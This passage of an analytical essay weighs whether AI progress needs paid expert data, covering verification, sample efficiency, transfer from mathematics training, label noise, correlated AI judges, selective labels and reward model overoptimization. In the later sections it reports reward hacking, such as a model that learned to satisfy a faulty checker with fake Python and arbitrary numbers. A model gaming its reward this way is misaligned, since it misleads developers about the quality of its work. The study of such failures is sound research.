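The law also assumes that checking an answer is easier than producing it, which isn't always true. Wei himself gives exceptions. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

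One reply is to demand evidence along with the answer. It is hard to tell whether a large number is the product of two primes, but easy if someone supplies the primes. Similarly, finding a security hole in a program may take weeks, but confirming one that someone has pointed out is usually quick. Evidence also helps a lawyer check what a contract review reports. If a model claims that clause 14 lets the supplier leave at a month's notice, the lawyer can read clause 14. But to confirm that the review missed nothing, the lawyer has to read the whole contract, which is most of the original job.

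Models seem to be somewhat better at checking work than at producing it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge the steps of their own solutions to open-ended mathematics problems. According to human annotators, all three judged steps correctly more often than they produced correct ones. But *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to check less accurately on tasks where they solve fewer problems. Sudoku was among the exceptions, as models checked it better than their solving would suggest. A model is therefore likely to be a weaker grader on the tasks where developers most need one, unless the task has a shortcut for checking, as Sudoku does.

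### Data that builds a check

Wei points out that work done beforehand, such as writing an answer key or a good set of test cases, can make a task much easier to check. This makes the argument more than a simple objection to domain data. *Rethinking Verifiability*, a blog post on the same subject, notes that without the key, checking the answer to a competition mathematics problem is almost as hard as solving it. Mathematics is considered a checkable field partly because people wrote down the answers.

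In the 2026 conversation, Karpathy said that "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent" and suggested having a council of models judge writing. How much to rely on such a check depends on what it measures.

In some fields a program can produce the tasks and the checks together. *RLVE* (2025) pairs a problem generator with a checking program, so a model can practise on any number of new Sudokus without stored solutions. For tasks from real use, *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes the checks automatically. On a benchmark of command-line work, the generated checks erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, so training on them would discourage some good work. The official checks more often accepted wrong solutions, which training would then reinforce.

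For legal work, *Closing the Loop* (2026) argues for a design borrowed from mathematics, in which a language model proposes legal reasoning and a formal verifier accepts or rejects it. The verifier could catch a conclusion that doesn't follow from the rules, but it would help much less in deciding whether a particular client should worry about a valid but unusual clause.

Domain data can therefore provide examples of how people do the work, or it can be used to build a check that scores attempts the check's makers never saw. The same item may serve both purposes. In a solved mathematics problem, the worked solution is an example, and the final answer can be used to check other attempts.

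Another thousand contracts reviewed by lawyers would mostly give a model more examples. A developer could score the model's review of a contract by comparing it with a lawyer's, but this would measure how closely the two matched, and the model might lose marks for catching a danger the lawyer had missed. A rubric has the same weakness if its criteria come only from what reviewers usually flag. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) gives a reason to think that a model may need fewer samples to learn to judge work than to do it. That would make a learned judge cheaper to train, but it wouldn't make the judge more accurate than the verdicts it learned from.

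Developers could use other legal data to build a better check. They could plant a harmful clause in a sound contract and score a review on whether it finds the clause, although this would cover only the dangers somebody thought to plant. They could also trace signed contracts to see which clauses led to losses, but this would be slow and yield few cases. The $34 million legal programme could pay for either kind of data. More expert reviews would bring the model closer to the experts, while tracing contracts might reveal where the experts were wrong.

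## The case that better learning will reduce the need for domain data

On a third view, today's models need so much domain data because they learn inefficiently and carry too little from one task to another, and the shortage will ease once researchers fix that. Researchers usually call the missing quality sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A trainee lawyer learns to review contracts from perhaps a few hundred of them, with a supervisor's comments and no automatic check, so competence at this kind of work can't strictly require either a verifier or a huge number of expert examples.

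### How far models are from people

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million words by adulthood. Developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. If each token counts as a word, 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times what a person hears and reads by adulthood.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the model also learns dozens of languages and something about nearly every profession. Patel's better evidence is that even after pretraining, a model needs a great deal of data for each new skill, while an educated adult doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language.

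One defence of the models is that evolution did the pretraining for people. Patel replies that the human genome holds about three gigabytes and a leading model takes up terabytes, so the genome has no room for that much learned detail. He thinks evolution more likely produced a good way to learn. Another defence is that people also learn from sight and sound, but people born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else.

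The last defence is size. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, while Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts), and larger models do learn more from the same text. A formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced the Chinchilla model, shows how much this could help. It predicts a model's loss *L*, its average penalty when predicting text, from its number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*:

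L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

*E* is the loss that no amount of training removes. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. *Exploring Graph Representations of Logical Forms for Language Modeling* (2025) lists the fitted exponents as α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*. Suppose a developer has split its budget between the two so as to get the lowest possible loss. Making the model 1% larger would then mean using about 1% less text. The size term would fall by α% of itself and the data term would rise by β% of itself. At the best split these two changes cancel out:

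α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

So the size term is β/α, or 0.82, times as large as the data term, and the two together are 1.82 times the data term. In an infinitely large model the size term disappears. The data term can then grow to 1.82 times its old value before the loss gets any worse, which means the amount of text can shrink by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β) = 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

Patel rounds this to ten. The result depends only on the exponents, and would be about 7 if both were 0.35. Starting from 10 trillion tokens, an infinitely large model would still need about 1.2 trillion, nearly 6,000 times what a person gets.

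The formula may not hold when extrapolated to infinite model size, and it covers only training in which the model sees the text once. Still, the gap is so wide that size alone looks very unlikely to close it. This weakens the case for reaching human efficiency by building bigger models, but a different method of learning might still get there.

### Finding a better way to learn

Forethought grants that automating the whole economy with today's methods would take a huge amount of data, possibly millions of recorded pieces of work for every job, but argues that developers will use better methods. It expects AI to first become good enough at AI research to speed up the field enormously, and automated researchers to then find a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as a person. Developers would need data on most other jobs only after that, and no more than a human trainee needs.

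Forethought argues that a learning algorithm developed on virtual tasks inside a data centre could still work in a real office, because the algorithm can transfer to new domains even when the networks it trains can't. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the learning algorithm AlphaZero mastered both games. Similarly, a physicist can't step into a doctor's job, but the same brain could have learned medicine. Human learning evolved for hunting on the savannah, and people now use it for string theory.

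The comparison with people is fairly accurate. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) collects evidence that human expertise is narrow too. When researchers changed the rules of bridge, stronger players had more trouble adapting than weaker ones, and expert accountants struggled more than novices to apply a new tax law.

AlphaZero is a less helpful example, because chess and Go both end with an indisputable result. It shows that an algorithm can transfer between tasks that both provide excellent feedback, but contract review doesn't provide it. The human example is stronger because people also learn trades where feedback is poor.

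Forethought suggests several routes to such an algorithm. One is more efficient training from scratch, although it admits that it is unclear how much this has improved for language models. Another is learning from the material the model is given while it works, which already takes far fewer examples than training. AI could also turn a little real data into a lot of practice material, or find a new approach. Researchers would develop a method on some digital tasks and then test it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft or a government's outdated IT systems.

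Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that automated researchers could tell a better learning algorithm from a worse one without a varied set of real problems. The researchers could partly get around this by training on checkable tasks with the scores hidden or corrupted, then using the true scores only to compare algorithms at the end. This would favour algorithms that cope with bad feedback, but the researchers would have to guess what kinds of bad feedback real jobs involve.

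If such an algorithm existed, collecting the data could be quick. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras for four months, which would produce about 300 years of experience per job. Forethought expects AI to learn most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the research boom.

Companies might refuse to share their data. It often protects them from competitors, and AI suppliers currently win business by promising never to train on it. Forethought thinks that very high prices would persuade some firms, and that others would accept exclusive deals, in which the trained model works only for the firm that supplied the data. It concedes that these models would learn more slowly than one trained on pooled data, and that firms may distrust the AI company or face resistance from their own employees.

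Forethought makes a more serious concession, that what models learn through reinforcement learning still generalises in a fairly limited way. If that continues, the first step, automating AI research, may itself require recordings or training tasks for most parts of a researcher's job, including judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Little such data exists, so developers might have to collect a lot of domain data before better learning could reduce the need for it.

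### What 300 years of recordings would leave out

Reed also argues that sample efficiency doesn't help where the relevant data doesn't exist. For most tasks, the internet contains advice and commentary but no record of anyone doing the work. He says Claude can write persuasively about the board game Dominion without being very good at playing it. Recordings of people working would fill that gap for many jobs, but they wouldn't necessarily show whether the work was good.

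Records of legal work would contain many hints about its quality, such as a supervisor rewriting a clause, the other side refusing to sign, or a client complaining. Human trainees learn from these hints, and a model that learns as efficiently should be able to do the same. Lawyers become as reliable as they are without a definitive check on their work, which is a reason to doubt that reliability requires one.

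But 300 years of experience made up of four-month pieces would never show both a decision and a result that came years later. No lawyer in the sample would sign a contract and then see a court scrutinize it three years later. If 1,000 executives recorded their work, the data would contain 300 years of strategic planning but would not follow a single five-year plan from start to finish. A developer could add older records, but only if firms had kept them, and most contracts never lead to a dispute.

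A more efficient learner would need fewer disputes to work out which clauses are dangerous, but it would still need some. Without them, it would also learn the mistakes that lawyers share, and would learn them faster than today's models do.

Some evidence doesn't exist until somebody acts. Reed's example is the market, where nobody knows what millions of customers will prefer until they have options to choose between. No algorithm can extract those preferences from recordings made beforehand.

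Forethought could accept much of this, because automating a job only requires doing it about as well as people do. Matching human performance would be valuable in contract review, but it is less impressive for a five-year strategy, because it is hard to tell how good people are at planning one.

### How much expert data progress needs now

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, makes a narrower claim that doesn't depend on a future algorithm. In 2026 he estimated that if each AI company spent a fixed $100 million or so a year on having experts write or label individual pieces of data, AI progress would be less than 25% slower, so a year's progress would take at most 16 months.

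The limit would probably hurt. Mercor's sales to developers of general-purpose models ran at about $1.1 billion a year in the first half of 2026. If six companies had split that equally, each would have paid this one supplier more than $180 million a year.

Greenblatt thinks progress would mostly continue because companies spend much more on researchers, and especially on computing for experiments. He also thinks that AI is speeding up the production of training data, and that most labelling requires decent general judgement rather than more expertise than the model has. Finally, he believes skills transfer across fields. Anthropic doesn't seem to be hiring many mathematicians and security experts to label data, yet its models keep improving in both fields.

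Greenblatt and Patel, who thinks better data has driven most recent progress, disagree partly because they count different things as data. Greenblatt treats better methods of filtering web text as research, since the person who develops them hardly needs to read the documents. In their experiment, Patel and Han counted the filtered text as better data, so their finding that newer text contributed more than newer recipes is compatible with Greenblatt's claim. Greenblatt and Patel do disagree about whether progress depends on paying experts in each field, as Patel believes.

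Greenblatt's 25% is a judgement about AI progress as a whole, and his two examples are fields where a computer can check much of the work. A limit on expert data might barely slow progress in mathematics but badly slow it in contract review, and the overall figure could still be below 25%. For work that is hard to check, a lot depends on how far skills learned elsewhere carry over.

### What mathematical training does for other tasks

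We have good reason to expect some transfer from checkable tasks to other fields. Toner points out that models trained on mathematics and code learn to detect a mistake, go back and try again, and to split a problem into parts. Both skills are useful in almost any field. She guesses that training on checkable tasks will help enough that other fields will need only small, hand-picked datasets, though "small" might still mean thousands of examples per field.

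Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the same 14-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics in different ways. One version learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. Another learned by imitating correct solutions written by a larger model. The average mathematics score rose from 27.7 to 53.8 with reinforcement learning and to 49.8 with imitation. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation, the score rose from 45.7 to 53.2 with reinforcement learning but fell to 21.1 with imitation. So the training method mattered more than the subject for performance outside mathematics.

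In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later applied reinforcement learning to the same base model with problems from the same collection and got much less encouraging results.

| Test | Huan and colleagues: before → after | Cheng, Huang and colleagues: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 → 55.7 | 14.3 → 33.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 |
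| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented claims) | 35.7 → 40.7 | 35.8 → 29.1 |

The second run also gained less in mathematics, which may explain some of the difference but can't explain why instruction-following got worse. Transfer also depended on the model. After mathematical training, Qwen's score on a tool-use test fell from 30.9 to 22.7, while Google's Gemma 3 rose from 43.3 to 52.6.

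Both teams' trained models scored about 66 on planning, but one team measured the untrained model at 10.7 and the other at 54.3. Most of the larger gain may therefore reflect how that team tested the untrained model. An untrained base model often fails to put its answer where the grader looks for it, so training can raise its score without improving its reasoning. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* reports that a base model scored only 13% on a standard mathematics test, largely because it ignored the required answer format.

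One way to avoid this problem is to start with a model that already follows instructions well, as *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) did with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Mathematical training raised the model's AIME 2026 score from 53.1 to 58.4 and its score on GPQA, a science test, from 57.2 to 61.8. Its score rose only from 59.6 to 60.6 on one programming test and from 83.8 to 84.1 on instruction-following, and it fell from 63.9 to 63.1 on tool use. The training helped with science, which involves a lot of calculation, but made little difference to the other three skills.

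Even among fields where answers can be checked, training on one doesn't always help with another. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,000 tasks from one of six fields at a time and tested them on all six. The models improved at mathematics, code and science after training on other fields. They improved meaningfully at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will output, and questions about tables only after training on tasks of the same kind. The team attributes this to pretraining, which had already covered the first three fields so heavily that almost any practice could draw out that knowledge. Within each field, harder tests benefited less from training on other fields.

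If this explanation is right, it weakens the case that transfer will replace domain data, because transfer would work best where the model had already seen the most data.

### Reasoning habits and judgement

A model could score higher because it reasons more carefully or because it has become better at telling good work from bad. Contract review requires both skills, but clients pay lawyers for the second one.

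Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared how their model solved 240 questions before and after training on mathematics. With 16 attempts per question, the average number of distinct strategies fell from 3.24 to 2.66. About 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the untrained model's attempts at that question. The model may have learned these strategies during training, or they may have been too rare to show up before. The researchers think training mainly changes which strategies a model prefers. This change helps on a new task if the favoured strategy suits the task, and hurts if the task needs a strategy that training has suppressed.

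In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested whether training a small model on school mathematics made it better at recognising mistakes. They planted mistakes in worked solutions and tried to detect them from the model's internal activity in 13 snapshots taken during training. The detectors' accuracy hardly changed, staying between 0.80 and 0.84 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model had only about a billion parameters, so this is weak evidence. But if training on mathematics doesn't make a model better at recognising mathematical mistakes, it seems unlikely to make it better at recognising legal ones.

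Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) report the closest test of whether training transfers to work without an answer key in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model with the same procedure and 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and the source of the reward. Some copies were trained on mathematics and rewarded for correct answers. Others were trained on open-ended requests, and a reward model scored their answers. Another model then judged both groups' answers to new open-ended requests in two tests, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

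| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Open-ended requests, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Mathematics first, then open-ended requests | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |

Training on mathematics helped a lot with open-ended requests, but training on open-ended requests helped far more. More checkable data didn't close the gap, as a similar model trained on 46 times as many questions with known answers scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Training on open-ended requests improved performance in mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did.

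The last row is relevant to Toner's guess. If training on mathematics helped a model learn other things faster, the copy that started with mathematics should have learned more from the same 5,000 open-ended requests. It did slightly better on one test and clearly worse on the other. Larger models might behave differently, and Yin and colleagues didn't test long reasoning or long tasks.

The evidence does support part of her guess, though. A few thousand prompts from the right field made a big difference, so the necessary dataset may be fairly small. The prompts were cheap, but the reward model that scored the answers had already learned from a large collection of human preferences. For contract review, a developer would have to get those preferences from lawyers.

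## What more labels can and cannot correct

Lawyers who sell their judgements to a developer will sometimes be wrong. Whether the developer can fix this by buying more judgements depends on the kind of mistakes the lawyers make, and statistics gives a fairly exact answer for each kind.

### Three parts of an error

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a certain clause costs the client money. It asks *n* lawyers, averages their estimates, and uses the average to predict what will happen under one new contract. If the lawyers answer independently, the expected squared error of that prediction is

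bias² + s²/n + unpredictability.

Bias is the gap between the truth and what lawyers of this kind would say on average. The second term is the variance, where *s* measures how widely individual lawyers' answers vary around that average. Unpredictability is the role of luck in the outcome, since even a clause of known risk harms some clients and not others.

Say the clause costs money in 10% of contracts, the lawyers' estimates centre on 15%, and they typically scatter by 10 percentage points. If a loss counts as 100 and no loss as 0, the terms come to this:

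| Lawyers | Bias² | Variance | Unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 100 | 900 | 1,025 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 900 | 950 |
| 100 | 25 | 1 | 900 | 926 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 0.01 | 900 | 925.01 |

More lawyers reduce only the variance. Unpredictability is by far the largest term, and another opinion about the clause doesn't reduce it, although a new fact about the contract might, such as that the customer is nearly bankrupt. A developer can often tolerate the unpredictability, because it needs the 10% figure to decide what removing the clause is worth but doesn't need to foresee each loss. The bias does more harm, because a client who believes the 15% figure may pay 50% more than the removal is worth.

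### When mistakes are random

Random mistakes are the optimists' best case. In 1988 Angluin and Laird analysed yes-or-no labels that are each wrong with the same probability *e*, independently of one another. As Diochnos shows in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), a rule that is truly wrong on a share *r* of cases will disagree with such labels on a share

e + r(1 − 2e).

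When 30% of labels are wrong, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of them, and a rule that gets a tenth of cases wrong disagrees with 34%. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will still find the perfect rule, given enough data. But the wrong labels shrink the gap between the two rules from 10 percentage points to 4. The number of labels needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many labels as if they were all correct, where *e* is the share that are wrong. That factor is 1.6 when 10% of labels are wrong, 6.25 at 30%, and 25 at 40%. At 50%, the labels are random, so adding more doesn't help.

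The developer could instead have several people label each case and use the majority label. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) compares the two approaches and finds the same factor in both, with majority voting slightly worse.

Collecting about six times as many tasks is affordable. The $34 million legal programme would grow from 10,000 tasks to 62,500 and cost about $213 million, or 0.15% of what American lawyers earn in a year.

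The calculation assumes that mistakes in the labels are random, independent and occur at a rate below half, that the training cases resemble those the model will meet, and that the rules the learner considers include a correct one. It also assumes that the learner can find the rule that fits best, which Diochnos shows can take an impractical amount of computing even for simple kinds of rule. The formula gives a sufficient number of labels, so it is a guide to how the need for labels grows, not a forecast for any particular language model.

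Reinforcement learning with a faulty checker behaves in a broadly similar way. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such faults and concludes that random ones mostly slow training down. In one of these studies, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, compared with 76% after training with correct rewards. However, a Llama model of similar size collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

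### When graders share a mistake

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that every case has the same chance of a wrong label. Suppose lawyers mislabel 3% of clauses, but all their mistakes concern one unusual type that makes up 5% of clauses. They then mislabel 60% of that type. A learner that follows the majority of labels will get that type wrong every time, so its error rate across all clauses will be 5%, higher than the lawyers' 3%. In the earlier example, where every case had the same chance of a wrong label, the learner could end up perfect even though 30% of the labels were wrong.

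Random mistakes are also easier to notice than consistent ones. If the learner can choose a correct rule, the share of labels that even the best-fitting rule can't match is roughly the share that are wrong. Consistent mistakes add little to that share, because a rule that makes the same mistakes fits the labels well.

A theorem by Kearns and Li, which Diochnos also explains, shows that a small share of misleading data can keep a learner from being reliable. If a saboteur can replace some of the training examples, the learner can guarantee an error rate below 5% only when fewer than about 4.8% of the examples are sabotaged. At that level, the saboteur can pick a situation that makes up 5% of cases and show it with the wrong label exactly as often as with the right one. The data then look the same whichever label is right, so no amount of data can show which one is. A habit that lawyers share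 about one rare clause can do similar damage, even if nobody intends it.

Asking more people doesn't solve this. Suppose graders compare two answers to a history question, a confident one that is wrong and a hesitant one that is right. Each grader decides alone and has a 55% chance of preferring the confident answer. The table shows the chance that the majority chooses wrongly, both for this question and for one where each grader has only a 30% chance of being wrong.

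| Graders | Majority wrong, if each has a 55% chance of error | Majority wrong, if each has a 30% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 30% |
| 11 | 63% | 8% |
| 101 | 84% | Under 0.01% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | Practically never |

The right-hand column illustrates Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result that a majority of independent voters becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows, provided each is more often right than wrong. In the middle column, each voter is more often wrong than right, so adding voters makes the majority almost certain to be wrong. A few graders would disagree visibly, which might prompt someone to look up the answer. With 1,001 graders, the developer gets a clear majority for the wrong answer, and a reward model trained on many such results would learn to score confident answers higher.

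The 55% is invented, but the tendency is real. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write in either an assertive or a cautious tone and paid crowdworkers to mark the factual errors. They also checked a sample carefully themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and missed more when the tone was assertive. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The crowd therefore wrongly rated the cautious answers as less accurate, and a larger crowd would probably have done the same. The study used 2023 models, and the researchers did the expert grading themselves, though they had no obvious reason to favour cautious answers.

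### Panels of AI judges

Developers often replace human graders with several language models, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent judges that a panel of *k* is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)c),

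where *c* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli measured it at 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. However many similar judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right 72% of the time, while nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The answer key may explain part of this shortfall, because it was the majority view of 100 people on questions that were often ambiguous. But the panel was worth about two independent judges on a different kind of test as well, in which the models chose the better of two responses.

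Better models don't necessarily fix the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim examined GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies. In one test, each model was right on 91 to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models made the panel more independent but slightly less accurate.

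Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges on a small set of examples whose answers the developer trusts, to find out which mistakes the judges share. This is a different kind of data from more votes, and it mainly helps detect shared mistakes but does little to improve the votes themselves. Kohli found that even with access to the right answers, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

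Consistent mistakes matter even more in reinforcement learning, because the model can learn to produce the wrong answers that the checker accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on arithmetic with a checker they had deliberately made inaccurate. Moderate random mistakes slowed training without much effect on the final result. But when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write something resembling Python code followed by an arbitrary number, and it solved 0.6% of problems instead of 85.6%. Training could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, so a low error rate on answers collected before training is weak evidence that a checker is safe to train on.

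### When the records are a skewed sample

Labels can mislead even if every one of them is correct, because the cases with labels may differ from the cases without. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the resulting error in an average:

sample average − true average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ.

*N* is the size of the population, and *n* is the number of people or cases in the records. The standard deviation σ measures how much the quantity of interest varies across the population. Meng calls the remaining term, ρ, the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across the population, between the quantity and a variable that is 1 for each person or case in the records and 0 for the rest. If being recorded is unrelated to the quantity, ρ is close to zero.

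Meng applied this to the 2016 American presidential election. Trump's supporters were slightly less likely to report their preference to a large survey, and he estimated ρ at about −0.005. Suppose 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, answer such a survey. For a nearly even split σ is about 0.5, so the error is

−0.005 × √99 × 0.5 ≈ −0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points too low. A random sample of 400 people would typically miss by the same amount. To halve the error without reducing ρ, the survey would need about four times as many people, over nine million, whereas the random sample would need 1,600.

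COVID-19 vaccination provided an unusually good test because officials counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official figures for adults who had received a first dose.

| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
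| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 per round | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

The United States has roughly 250 million adults, so by Meng's formula a correlation of only about 0.01 would produce the 17-point error. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people, although its margin of error was too small to see on a chart. The error arose partly because the survey included too few people without a college degree, who were less likely to have had the vaccine. Axios-Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a list of addresses and gave internet access to people who had none.

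*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply defending the Facebook survey, objects that the data defect correlation leaves out errors unrelated to sampling and doesn't show whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The point about trends is reasonable in principle, since a constant bias cancels out when one week is compared with the next. But this survey's bias grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

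A developer who collected court judgments to learn which clauses cause losses would have a similar problem, since companies settle many disputes privately and the rest are not a random sample. Still, Meng's formula concerns averages, and a model that predicts individual cases can tolerate some skew. If the records contain too many large contracts, for example, the model can learn about large and small ones separately. It can do this only if the records include whatever determined which disputes reached judgment.

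### When nobody sees the alternative

Past decisions often determine which outcomes anyone can observe. A bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Lakkaraju and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in 2017. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains their main example, bail, where a court can learn whether a defendant would fail to appear only by releasing them.

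*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the problem in lending. If the bank bases its decisions only on facts in its records, a model can in principle allow for the selection, although it has to extrapolate to kinds of applicant the bank never accepts. The problem is harder when decisions also depend on something outside the records. For example, a loan officer may reject anyone with a court order for an unpaid debt, even though the bank's scoring model doesn't include such orders.

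A bank's model might have the same data on 200 loan applicants, even though half of them have a court order. Those with an order would default 40% of the time, and the rest would default 5% of the time. The loan officer rejects everyone with an order, so the default rate in the bank's records is 5%, while the rate for the whole group would be 22.5%. If the bank relied on the model alone, it would lend to all 200 and lose far more than it expected. Ten times as many records from the same officer wouldn't correct this, because their default rate would still be 5%.

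Lending to randomly chosen applicants from this group would allow the lender to estimate their true default rate. A hundred such loans would put it at about 22.5%, give or take 4 points, but would also lead to 17 or 18 more defaults than a hundred ordinary loans.

Kozodoi and colleagues had a rare dataset of this kind, from a lender that had approved some loans at random. They used it to test reject inference, in which the bank guesses how rejected applicants would have behaved and adds the guesses to the training data. Reject inference improved predictions only modestly. Correcting the estimate of how well a model would perform on all applicants was more useful, and using the corrected estimate to decide how many loans to approve raised profit by about 8%. They also found that testing such methods on previously accepted customers gives misleading results, so a bank that relies on its usual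 records can miss the fault during testing as well as training.

Courts can't release defendants at random, and hospitals can't withhold treatment to see whether an alarm was right. Comparing decision-makers who differ in strictness can partly substitute for such experiments, if similar cases reach all of them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that this problem is greatest in fields where people currently trust only humans to decide. In those fields, any data for testing an AI system comes from the human decisions it is supposed to improve on.

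Contract review has the same gap. If lawyers always strike out a certain clause, nobody finds out whether it would have done any harm. A firm would learn more by leaving the clause in a random selection of low-value contracts, though it might wait years for the answer.

The table sets out which purchases would help with each fault.

| Fault | Effect of more of the same data | Data that would help |
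|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes in labels | The mistakes average out, at about six times the number of labels if 30% are wrong | More labels, or several graders for each case |
| A mistake that graders share | The wrong answer looks more certain | A small set of cases checked against facts or outcomes |
| Luck in individual outcomes | Better knowledge of the odds, but little help with a single case | New facts about each case |
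| A skewed sample | A narrower margin of error around the wrong figure, unless the records cover nearly everyone | A small random sample, or a record of what determined the selection |
| No outcomes for rejected options | More detail about the options people already choose | Random approvals, or similar cases that other people decided differently |

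## Human judgement as the training signal

A developer who has no test for whether an answer is good can try to build one from expert judgement. If lawyers compare enough contract reviews, or describe carefully enough what a good review contains, the developer can turn their judgement into a score for reinforcement learning. Errors in that judgement matter more here than in most uses of labels, because training tends to push the model towards any bad answers that score well.

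### From verdicts to a score

To create preference pairs, lawyers compare two reviews that the model has written and choose the better one. A reward model trained on their choices then scores the model's later reviews. Lawyers don't read these later reviews, so a few thousand choices can guide training on millions of reviews.

But training changes the reviews. The lawyers compared reviews by the original model, so the reward model learned to tell good reviews from bad ones of that kind. If the longer review was usually better, the reward model may have learned to reward length. That does little harm at first. But once training has made the reviews three times as long as any the lawyers compared, the reward model still favours longer ones, even though the extra text may only waste the client's time.

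In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested what happens when a language model is optimised against a learned copy of a judge. Paying people to judge so many answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against one of these copies and checked how the original reward model scored the results.

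To track how far the language model had moved from its starting point, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If *d* is the square root of that divergence, the true score *R* (the original judge's score, counted from zero at the start) followed one of two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

In best-of-n, the model writes *n* answers and keeps the one that the copy scores highest. The constant α describes how quickly quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly the copy's errors lower it. The true score rises to a peak, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, and then falls. The copy's own score keeps rising past that point, so a developer who watched only that score would not notice the answers getting worse.

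Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after trying values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

They also considered whether random errors in the copy could explain the fall. Suppose the copy's score is the true score plus well-behaved noise that has nothing to do with the answer's quality. Then each extra point on the copy is worth, on average,

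(variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of noise)
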